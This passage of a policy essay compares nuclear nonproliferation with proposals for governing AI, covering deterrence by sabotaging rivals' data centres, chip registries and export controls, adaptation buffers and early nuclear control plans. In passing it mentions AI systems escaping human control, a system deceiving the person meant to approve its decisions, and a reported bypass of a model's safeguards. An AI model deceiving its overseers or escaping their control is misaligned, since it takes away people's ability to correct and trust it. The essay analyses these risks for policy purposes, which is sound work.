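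The usual reply is that governments accepted the inequality because it made them safer. A country in Latin America or South-East Asia gains more from knowing that its neighbours have no bomb than it would from a modest cut in American warheads. Allies such as West Germany and Japan also received protection that would have been expensive to provide themselves. On this view, governments may resent being divided into two classes and still prefer that to having no nonproliferation regime.

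The reply explains why states stay in the treaty better than it explains why they should think it fair. Germany, Italy and Switzerland had all opposed an indefinite treaty in the 1960s, but by 1995 they no longer saw much use in keeping their options open, because the Soviet threat was gone. States without a powerful protector made the same promise and got less in return. Iran made a version of this complaint in 2026. Although Iran had hidden nuclear work of its own, the complaint had some basis, because the two states that bombed its safeguarded plants both have nuclear weapons, and one of them has never joined the NPT.

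In 2017, 122 governments voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, largely out of frustration with Article VI. It came into force in 2021, and no nuclear-armed state has signed it. The governments that joined it stayed in the NPT.

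## The case for separate AI rules for leading powers and for everyone else

The division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them has drawn complaints for more than half a century, so copying it for AI requires a good reason. The best reason is that AI poses two dangers with different causes. The United States and China may take reckless risks with their most capable systems because each fears that the other will get ahead. A terrorist group, a criminal or a small hostile state may also get hold of a system good enough to help it spread a disease or shut down a power grid.

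A rule written for one of these dangers does little about the other. If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop training systems above a certain size, a model below the limit might still be capable enough in virology to guide an amateur, and anyone could use it once its developer published the weights. If governments instead kept every advanced chip away from terrorists, the two leading powers would still have all the chips they needed for a race.

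The tools differ as well. Two governments can negotiate, watch each other's data centres and threaten to retaliate. Threats do not work on a group that nobody has identified, so governments have to keep the capability out of its hands. If the United States and China both have a model that can design a pathogen, one more copy hardly affects the balance between them, just as one more warhead hardly affects the balance between two large arsenals. But that copy might give a small group a weapon it could never have made alone.

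### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan of this kind. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote it. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

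*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state racing towards superintelligence threatens its rival whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, it could invent weapons that end nuclear deterrence, such as sensors that reveal every submarine or a missile defence that stops any retaliation. If it fails, it could lose control of the system, and other countries would suffer too. The paper considers a loss of control highly likely if a state lets thousands of AI systems design their own successors at full speed. It argues that a rival expecting either outcome would rather sabotage the project than wait.

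Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Its threats form a ladder:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and get into their devices and buildings.
2. Saboteurs secretly corrupt training, so that the finished system performs poorly, or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power stations that supply them.
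4. Armed forces bomb the same targets.
5. The conflict widens to many data centres, or to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They expect states to stop well short of the fourth step. They argue that the attacker has the advantage because no country can currently defend a large above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and give saboteurs years to interfere. They believe this standoff already exists and that states need only recognise it, without lengthy treaty negotiations.

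In that respect MAIM resembles the nuclear standoff before SALT, when each superpower could destroy the other but no treaty limited their long-range forces. As a next step, Hendrycks and colleagues propose an understanding, modelled on the ABM Treaty, that neither side will fortify its data centres. They also want each side to build data centres far from cities, explain in advance how its threats would escalate, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complies, so that no foreign official would see trade secrets. These measures would amount to arms control, but the plan sets no ceiling on what either side may build.

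MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests. Under nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate if it is attacked, whereas under MAIM it threatens a country that has not attacked anyone, to stop it from completing an AI project. Closer precedents are Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's enrichment programme, which Hendrycks and his co-authors mention, and Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

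### Keeping AI from rogue actors

The other half of the plan concerns "rogue actors", by which Hendrycks and his co-authors mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They start with compute security, which means knowing where every high-end AI chip is. Sellers would need a licence that named the buyer, and owners would report any resale. Officials would visit data centres and monitor them with tamper-evident cameras. A chip could also help to locate itself by exchanging signals with several landmarks at known locations. The signal delays would place it to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to identify the country, and a smuggled chip could then switch itself off.

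Information security protects the model weights and the research behind them. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to be able to stop well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, but not a superpower's spies. Stopping those spies would take years, and it would probably mean removing the Chinese citizens who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. It would also make sabotage more likely, since a rival that could no longer see into a project would fear the worst. The two halves of the plan fit together best here, because the superpowers can still see into each other's projects while terrorists are kept out.

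Some models would remain available to the public, so the plan also relies on safeguards on the systems themselves. Companies would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and verify the identity of customers who need sensitive abilities, such as virologists. Governments would test the safeguards. A developer would be presumed partly liable if someone used its system to cause mass harm. Because safeguards are easy to remove from published models, the plan proposes an international ban on releasing any that match an expert virologist, which is the closest it comes to an absolute threshold.

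The NPT is about states, so Hendrycks and his co-authors are not quite right to describe it as uniting the powers to keep nuclear material from terrorists. The Nunn–Lugar programme, which they also cite, is a better precedent. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its loose uranium and chemical weapons, because neither country wanted thieves to get them. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, doubts that nonproliferation suits AI at all. Even Hendrycks and his co-authors regard it as a way to buy time while societies strengthen their defences.

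### Proposals closer to a treaty

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024), proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that resembles the nuclear rule that members may export only to states under safeguards. Members of the agreement would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state without approved safety rules for frontier AI. An International AI Agency would write the standards and check compliance.

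The agreement could start with a few countries because the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield notes that each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an advanced AI chip have one to three. Most buyers of electronics would not notice the rule, which would cover roughly one chip in 400,000.

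Checking would begin by numbering each chip and registering its owner. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to set up the registry. Auditors would then visit a random sample of sites. Missing a few chips would be acceptable, because a frontier training run needs an enormous number of them. Later the agency might inspect the largest data centres, though Belfield points out that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections.

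States could buy chips and share in the agency's programmes to spread the benefits of AI only if they complied. Belfield expects this pressure to work fairly quickly because chips, unlike uranium, go out of date within a few years, so no state can rely on a stockpile. The plan depends on frontier systems continuing to need vast amounts of compute, and Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if developers found ways to manage with less.

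In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe gives more thought to what outsiders would get. The title comes from Atoms for Peace, Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Under his proposal, members would regulate their own frontier developers, coordinate export controls against states that stayed out, and share the gains with poorer members. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, but most states willing to accept the terms could join. An international body would inspect members, and members would review one another. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of its chips.

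The benefits could include cheap access to models, reserved computing capacity or cash, and O'Keefe wants the poorer states to help design them from the start. He also sees a danger that a state might collect the benefits and then leave, as North Korea left the NPT. Donors therefore have a reason to prefer help they can stop, such as online access to a model, over chips or weights that the recipient would keep. Recipients may prefer chips or weights for the same reason. O'Keefe also admits that governments would find it harder to regulate their own military projects than private companies.

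In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that states could limit AI itself. Their reason is that an inspector who examined a general-purpose AI model closely enough to verify a limit might also learn about the country's weapons and industry, whereas an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the host's aircraft or tanks. They therefore reject an IAEA for AI and propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies.

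The cartel would restrict how its members put AI into weapons, so that others could tell military systems from civilian ones. Military AI might carry a digital watermark, run on special hardware or stay off civilian networks, and auditors would check for these features. States have made military and civilian technology distinguishable before. In the 1960s the superpowers launched long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos while space rockets still stood above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart.

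Outsiders would have to adopt the cartel's standards to receive advanced military AI from its members. Companies would join because governments are big customers and exclusion is expensive. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they stood to lose up to $600 million a year outside it. But the proposal mostly concerns armies, and a watermark on military systems would not stop someone from using a civilian model to design a pathogen.

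### Nuclear rules and their AI counterparts

The next table shows how closely these proposals match the nuclear rules. Most of the gaps are in the rules for the leading powers.

| Nuclear element | Proposed AI counterpart | Where it appears | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction | Hendrycks and colleagues | The attack comes before the rival has finished its system |
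| Limits on missile defence | An understanding not to fortify data centres | Hendrycks and colleagues | It preserves the ability to sabotage, while the ABM Treaty preserved the ability to retaliate |
| Equal ceilings on missiles and warheads | None | – | A regulator could refuse a risky training run, but no shared number caps the leaders |
| Inspections between rivals | Inspections of data centres, perhaps by AI systems | Hendrycks and colleagues | Inspectors might learn far more than they need to |
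| Promise not to build a bomb | Safety rules for frontier AI as a condition of buying chips | Belfield; O'Keefe | Members may build powerful systems if they meet the standards |
| Significant quantity of plutonium or uranium | Extra scrutiny above 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute; a ban on publishing models that match expert virologists | Belfield; Hendrycks and colleagues | Compute is only a rough guide to danger, and states have not agreed on the ban |
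| IAEA safeguards | An International AI Agency, with a chip registry and audits | Belfield | Counting chips does not show what they compute |
| Supplier controls | Joint export controls on chips | Belfield; O'Keefe | There are fewer suppliers, and far more legitimate buyers |
| Peaceful nuclear technology for members | Chips, access to models, cash | O'Keefe | Recipients could keep copies of any weights they received |
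| Promise of disarmament talks | None | – | The leaders would share benefits without promising to give up their lead |
| Fixed date that defines a nuclear power | None | – | The proposals disagree about who counts as a leader |

The last row matters most for China. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as one of the two powers that deter each other, and Vaynman and Volpe count it among the leading AI states. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely, because China is angry about export controls and the West fears spying. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should belong. In 1968 everyone knew which five states had tested a bomb, though some disliked the list. An AI treaty that excluded China would need some other way to deal with it, since it would still be the main rival.

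### What Washington and Beijing could agree on

Rivals can cooperate against newcomers while still competing with each other. In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and Grace Werner point out that the superpowers competed for nuclear dominance and reactor sales while supporting the same nonproliferation rules. They want the United States to take the same approach with China on AI.

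Supporters of separate rules argue that the United States cannot solve the problem by keeping China out. Chinese systems tend to match the best American ones some months later, and export controls have slowed China without stopping it. Each advance by the two countries also makes it easier for others to copy their work. A group that used a copied model to make a pathogen could harm both countries.

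Each government also needs the other's help, because a model published in one country is soon available everywhere. If American companies withheld a model that could help someone make a pathogen and a Chinese company published a comparable one, the American restraint would achieve little. The reverse is also true. Coe and Vaynman described the same problem between the superpowers, neither of which wanted to discipline its allies alone.

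The United States would gain a partner that can influence companies and customers Washington cannot. A reputation for safety might also make American products more attractive abroad, Brundage and Werner suggest. China would gain protection from the same attackers and, if Washington chose its words carefully, some assurance that the United States did not intend to use AI to undermine the Communist Party. Brundage and Werner think that assurance would give Chinese leaders room to be more careful. Without it, those leaders might cut corners on safety or bring forward an invasion of Taiwan. The two sides would probably check each other's promises by tracking the use of compute. They could start by testing the methods together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear explosions in the 1980s.

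Chips would be the hardest part of such a bargain, because American export controls mainly target China, and Beijing has little reason to help enforce a rule designed to keep chips from it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that if Washington guards its advanced chips like nuclear material, Beijing will do the same, but their own example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that sends chips illegally to China. An agreement against publishing or losing the most dangerous model weights would be easier, because China would own some of them.

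### Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks and his co-authors regard MAIM as potentially stable, provided that states maintain it carefully. An invented example shows how much depends on each side's guesses. Suppose a government thinks that losing the AI race would cost it 100. An open attack on its rival's data centres would work half the time and cost 20 in retaliation. Secret sabotage would work only one time in five, but would cost just 2. If *p* is the chance that the rival wins when left alone, the expected value of each option is:

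- Open attack: 50*p* − 20
- Secret sabotage: 20*p* − 2

The government does best to do nothing while *p* is below 10 per cent, to sabotage the project secretly between 10 and 60 per cent, and to attack openly above that. Sabotage would therefore start early and continue for a long time without necessarily stopping the project. An open attack is more likely to frighten the rival into stopping, but the threat of one would become credible only when the rival seemed close to success, and by then the rival might prefer to hurry. If one intelligence agency put *p* at 50 per cent and another at 70, they would give opposite advice about whether to bomb.

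Karl Mueller, a defence analyst who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, identifies several of the same weaknesses. The threat of retaliation cannot easily deter a country that expects to hide its attack. A country that is losing the race might gladly accept an exchange of attacks that damaged both sides' AI industries. The American AI industry is so large and spread out that crippling it by force would take a major attack, which could start a war. What leaders believe about a rival's system matters as much as what it can do. James Fearon, another contributor, thinks that even very advanced AI would not let a state disarm a nuclear rival. Leaders would have much less reason to attack if they agreed with him, but they might not agree.

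Hendrycks and colleagues see the unpredictability of AI training as an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover, but it also means that a government could mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. Sabotage could also drive development into hiding, as when Iraq responded to the bombing of Osirak with a secret nuclear programme. AI developers would find it harder to hide a giant data centre, at least while frontier training needs one.

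Supporters of MAIM can reply that governments would sabotage a threatening project with or without a theory, so it is better to agree on the ladder beforehand. They can also argue that inspections would narrow the disagreement over *p*. In the example, a government that could verify that its rival's chance was 30 per cent would have no reason to bomb the project. This is a good answer, but it relies more on inspections than on threats. The strongest version of the two-track structure would therefore need an agreement between the leading powers as well as a shared fear of sabotage.

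### Whether a club of two would limit itself

If two powers shut everyone else out, they might see no need to restrain themselves. The Soviet Union kept enlarging its stockpile for years after it signed the NPT. The AI proposals would mostly have members test their systems and meet safety standards, which is a weaker demand than a ceiling. Belfield wants his agency to promote frontier AI as well as make it safe, and he proposes that the United States, its allies and the big technology companies carry out the largest training runs together. Vaynman and Volpe say openly that their cartel would have one set of rules for members and stricter conditions for everyone else.

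The best reply is that the superpowers accepted SALT because they feared each other and the cost of an endless arms race, not out of generosity towards the excluded states. The leading AI powers could have a similar motive if they believed that a rival might lose control of its system, since the damage would cross borders. On this view, nobody should expect talks on limiting the spread of AI to produce restraint among the leading powers. The different motives behind the two tracks are one more reason to negotiate them separately.

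Keeping others out might make it easier for the leaders to limit themselves. The United States complained that the INF Treaty bound it while China was free to build the same missiles. If a third country could reach the AI frontier within a year, a pause agreed by the two leaders would give that country the lead, so neither leader would accept a pause. Chip controls would make it less likely that a third country could catch up that fast. They would not solve the problem entirely, because private companies and other powers, such as the European Union, already influence how AI develops. For that reason, Vaynman and Volpe think a deal between two governments would be too narrow.

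Vaynman and Volpe also argue that an agreement can survive the temptation to cheat only if a secret lead would be short and would not bring an overwhelming advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on sabotage because they fear such an advantage. If they are right, a government that kept to a treaty while its rival cheated could lose everything, and neither would dare to sign without very good inspections. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, a treaty would be much safer to sign, and governments would have much less reason to threaten each other's data centres.

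## The case for limiting the frontier and adapting to the spread

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who studies AI and national security at Georgetown University, thinks the plan by Hendrycks and his co-authors to keep dangerous AI from terrorists will fail over any period longer than a couple of years. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she agrees that AI may make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a new disease, that some people will try, and that governments are not ready to stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must therefore stop the capability from spreading.

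### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Her argument starts from two costs. Training the best system in the world costs more each year, while matching any particular system gets much cheaper once somebody has built it. In the invented example below, each year the first cost triples and the second falls by two-thirds.

| Year | Cost of training the best system | Cost of matching the best system of year 0 |
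|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $300 million | $33 million |
| 2 | $900 million | $11 million |
| 3 | $2.7 billion | $3.7 million |
| 4 | $8.1 billion | $1.2 million |

A rule about the best systems would still cover only a few companies in year 4, and their huge data centres would make them easy to find. A rule about the year-0 capability would also cover a few companies at first, but four years later it would have to cover everyone with $1.2 million, including small firms, universities and criminal gangs.

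Toner calls the best systems a frontier target and the year-0 capability a fixed-capability target. A frontier target moves as the leaders build, like the balance between two arsenals, while a fixed-capability target stays the same, like the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium. Terrorism involves a fixed-capability target because a novice trying to make smallpox needs a model that is good enough, whether or not a better one exists.

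Toner illustrates the problem with uranium. Suppose technical progress kept reducing how much uranium a small nuclear weapon needed, and how enriched it had to be. At first inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants and large stocks of uranium. Later they would have to watch many smaller sites, and eventually anyone with enough land would be a suspect, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more invasive and less effective every year. Nuclear technology did not develop that way, but Toner thinks AI is doing so. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years.

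Her conclusion depends on the cost falling far enough. If it stopped falling at a level only governments and large companies could afford, controls on a fixed capability might last for decades, as nuclear controls have.

A tool that fails to stop AI from spreading can still help limit the frontier. Export controls cannot stop somebody from putting eight AI chips in a basement, but they can limit who builds a cluster of several hundred thousand. Toner is pessimistic about using features built into chips against terrorists, but she thinks that with much more technical work, those features might help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

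Toner (2026), in her April *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, recommended that companies share the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, explain why they consider their precautions sufficient, and disclose how far AI is automating their own research. She does not propose a ceiling on the frontier, but her distinction suggests that governments could enforce one, at least while frontier systems need enormous amounts of compute. It does not show whether rival governments would agree to one.

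### The adaptation buffer

Toner proposes using the time before a capability spreads, rather than trying to stop the spread. She calls the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability the adaptation buffer. During that time, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner would lengthen the buffer in two ways. The first is to delay wide availability, which she supports even if people call it nonproliferation. Leading companies already keep their newest models private, and comparable open-weight models appear months or years later. The second is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation can begin before they arrive. Some companies run "uplift trials", which test how much a model helps people make a biological weapon. She thought it was already clear by 2025 that models would soon help novices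 make known pathogens, so the time to prepare had begun.

Forecasting could add more time than secrecy. If an open-weight copy appears six months after the original, forecasting the original a year ahead extends the time to prepare from six months to eighteen. The record of such forecasts is mixed. According to *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, researchers predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a test of software engineering would rise from about 60 to 87 per cent within a year or so. Leading models scored around 80 at the start of 2026, and Anthropic then reported 93 for Claude Mythos Preview. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. A rising score also does not show at what point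 a model becomes dangerous.

Anthropic tried something close to Toner's idea with Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected companies, through Project Glasswing. According to the Center for Public Policy and Private Enterprise's *The Deferral Trap*, the aim was to put defenders ahead before other developers had equivalent models. The defenders' lead may be short, since the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

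Defenders have to repair software flaws as well as find them. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the American think tank the Stimson Center, warns that the people who repair software often cannot keep up with the flaws already reported to them. Suppose defenders found 1,000 serious flaws at once and could repair 100 a month. After six months, 400 would still be open to anyone with a comparable model. Defenders would then need four more months or additional repair staff, and a better model for finding flaws would not help. The Trump administration has meanwhile proposed cutting $700 million from the federal agency responsible for cybersecurity.

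Toner acknowledges that adaptation might fail. If AI advances very quickly, governments might face several new kinds of attack within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Operators of power grids and water systems might be unable to rebuild their defences in time.

She also limits the argument to people who misuse AI. Societies have long experience adapting when new tools reach dangerous people, but they have never lived with machines more capable than themselves. She is therefore much less confident that adaptation can deal with AI systems that escape human control.

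### Reducing harm after a capability has spread

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe more systematically what preparation involves. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. They compare AI policy to climate policy, in which governments can cut emissions, adjust to the warming that happens anyway, or do both.

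Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and the harm has wider effects. Export controls and model safeguards act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, through what they call avoidance, defence and remedy. One of their examples is a terrorist attack on critical infrastructure, shown below for a power grid. The biology column applies the same steps to measures that Toner suggests. She offers them only as a sketch because she is not a biosecurity expert.

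| | Attack on a power grid | Attack with a disease |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous use | Terrorists use a model to find weaknesses in the grid's computers | A novice uses a model to plan how to make a virus |
| Avoidance | Detect intruders early, and cooperate across borders to prosecute them | Screen orders for synthetic DNA and control access to key materials |
| Initial harm | The attackers shut down part of the grid | The first people fall ill |
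| Defence | Find and repair flaws first, with the help of AI, and share warnings | Develop vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses |
| Wider effects | Hospitals lose power and businesses close | The disease spreads across the country |
| Remedy | Install backup power and practise restarting the grid | Detect the outbreak quickly, hand out stored protective equipment and expand vaccine production |

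The expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage from a success. Suppose there are four attempts a year, one in five succeeds, and each success costs $1 billion. The expected cost is $800 million a year. If the spread of AI raises the number of attempts to 16, the cost rises to $3.2 billion. Measures that halved each of the three factors would then cut it to $400 million, half the original cost. But three halvings offset only an eightfold increase in attempts. If attempts rose twentyfold, to 80, the cost would be $2 billion even with all the measures in place.

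*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that adaptation lowers net risk only if defences improve faster than open-weight models do and faster than attackers acquire those models. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a well-prepared country and too dangerous in a less prepared one. Unlike the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium, an AI threshold would have to account for how well the world could defend itself.

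Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which governments and companies assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. They define resilience as the capacity to adapt. Adaptation can be slow, and they point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well known. Resilience is also hard to measure, although *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) is one attempt.

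They present adaptation as an addition to controls on AI itself. They worry most that readers will take the paper as a reason to relax those controls or let companies release risky models. Like Toner, they want companies to release new systems in stages, which gives everyone else time to prepare.

Unlike her, they apply the same framework to loss of control. Their suggestions include limiting automated decisions in high-stakes fields and requiring a person to approve certain choices. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because their example is a society that gradually hands decisions to AI. Human approval could slow that process but would offer little protection from a system able to deceive the person approving.

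### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further than Toner. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they put resilience first and reject nonproliferation. They expect AI to change society as earlier general-purpose technologies did, at a speed that depends on adoption by people and institutions.

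Narayanan and Kapoor oppose relying on safeguards inside AI models because the requests a model receives usually don't reveal what the user intends. A criminal might ask it to summarise an employee's public posts and then to write a friendly, persuasive email. Both requests are ordinary, and only the criminal knows that they are part of a fraud. A model that refused every such request would be of little use to honest people. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and staff training.

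They also think nonproliferation creates its own dangers. If a few companies supply every model, a flaw in one model exposes everyone who uses it, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. A government that relies on keeping models secret is also badly exposed when somebody steals one. Most of the resilience measures they recommend, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would be useful even if their view of AI is wrong.

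In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they answer the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts much of their economic argument but thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. They give three signs that an action is extraordinary: it restricts people before anyone has shown that the harm will occur, it burdens companies that did not cause the harm, and it bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these signs apply, the stronger the justification should be. They regard export controls on chips as a modest step and voluntary testing before release as milder than most. A licence for every new model or a ban on open-weight models would need a much stronger justification.

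They support this with the history of computing. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, fearing that criminals would use it. It later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. For years, automated tools have also been better than people at finding some kinds of software flaw. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a standard part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that teenagers could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

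They accept that promoting open-weight models would make a superintelligent system harder to control, if anybody built one. They would still promote these models, but cautiously, and would be ready to change course. That is the least convincing part of their argument, because a government that changes its policy cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. This approach is reasonable only if warning signs would appear well before the dangerous release. They consider catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, so they see less need than Toner does for special rules at the frontier, beyond requirements such as transparency.

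Resilience also depends on governments doing routine work well. Lawmakers have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of local organisations have to improve their security. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the United States has been bad at this, which makes restrictions tempting because the president can impose them alone. The Stimson Center describes an example from June 2026. After Amazon reported a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, the White House barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic withdrew both because the rule was too complicated to follow. The government acted within days, but the vulnerable computer systems were no safer.

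### Why the nuclear model fits AI badly

Other critics dispute the comparison with nuclear weapons itself, first because AI has a much wider range of uses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, so tight controls on nuclear material inconvenience relatively few people. Equally tight controls on AI would affect most of the economy.

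Peaceful and military uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to weapons grade or extracting plutonium. But the same abilities that let a model help a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The nuclear distinction is less clear than Klyman and Piliero suggest, since Iran moved towards weapons-grade uranium in plants it had declared as civilian. Still, inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, while they would have no comparable way to tell whether a chemist or a terrorist is using a model.

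A published model can also spread without anybody noticing, whereas governments can often spot a reactor or a cross-border shipment of centrifuges. Private firms built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. An AI treaty would therefore have to restrain companies that make money by spreading their products.

The critics disagree about how well chip controls would work. Klyman and Piliero think that controls on compute could limit who builds the most advanced models, although they expect the models themselves to spread once they exist. AI Frontiers is more doubtful, citing large-scale smuggling and the likelihood that Chinese firms will eventually make comparable chips. If AI Frontiers is right, Toner's case for limiting the frontier would also weaken over time.

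AI Frontiers also points out that even a crude first nuclear weapon changes a country's position at once, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually as it improves. That is a good objection to a treaty that would divide states into those with AI and those without. It is less persuasive about terrorism, because a particular attack may require a minimum level of help, and a group with less may fail completely.

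Klyman and Piliero would rather limit how states behave than what they own. They cite the 2015 promise by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, and the Outer Space Treaty, which makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. Such rules could restrain governments and the firms they regulate. A terrorist group would not sign them, so defence would still matter.

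### Delay, and attacks that are hard to defend against

Supporters of a diffusion track can accept much of this and still want controls. When Toner pressed people who call for nonproliferation, she found that many wanted to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders a head start. She suspects that some of them worry more about losing control of AI but talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. She reads Hendrycks and his co-authors as wanting to stop the spread indefinitely, although they too describe controls as a way to buy time.

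Even a temporary delay can save many lives. Suppose that once a capability is widely available, each year brings a 2 per cent chance of an attack that kills a million people. Each year of delay then saves 20,000 lives on average, even if nobody uses the time to prepare. If people do prepare, the risk is also lower in every later year. The UK AI Security Institute similarly describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare for cyber attacks.

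The argument for delay is strongest where defence is weakest. Adaptation was never a comparable option for nuclear weapons, because no country could defend itself well enough to make the damage from a large strike tolerable. Biology may be closer to that situation than computing. Moulange argues in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that causing harm with biology takes far less effort than preventing it. According to *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thinks attackers have the advantage, though he thinks new technology might reverse it. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time.

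Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attacker needs much more than information. The attacker must also obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials would obstruct the attacker whether or not AI was involved, which makes defence look more promising than a comparison of viruses and vaccines suggests. But screening, like the nuclear suppliers' rules, may fail if even one capable seller does not check.

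Controls on the AI tools used in biology also have gaps. An article in Lawfare describes how models that generate new proteins are used with models that predict their shape, and how commercial laboratories can then make the proteins. Much of this software is openly available worldwide. Export controls may delay access to powerful computers, but they are unlikely to stop someone from adapting a free model with public data.

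## The case for one rule that binds leaders and latecomers alike

Toner doubts that societies can adapt to AI systems that escape human control. Other writers start from that danger and go further, concluding that every country and company should accept the same limit, including those now in the lead. A government that builds a nuclear bomb decides when to use it, so its neighbours care a great deal who is in charge. On this view, if nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people, it matters much less whether an American company, a Chinese ministry or a laboratory in a small country builds it first.

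### Nuclear rules for everyone

Governments have twice tried to write such a rule for nuclear weapons. The first attempt began with the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which the American government published in March 1946. The report was named after Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied many of the ideas.

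Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought inspection would fail if every country could legally run its own uranium and plutonium plants, because inspectors would have to guess what a government meant to do with them. They proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, while countries kept harmless uses such as medical research. Any dangerous plant outside the authority's control would break the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would alarm its rivals, who could then seize the ones on theirs. The NPT later let members enrich uranium themselves instead.

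Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Harry Truman chose to present the plan, made it harder to accept. In June 1946 he told the United Nations that violators should face certain punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed destroying all bombs first and settling the controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

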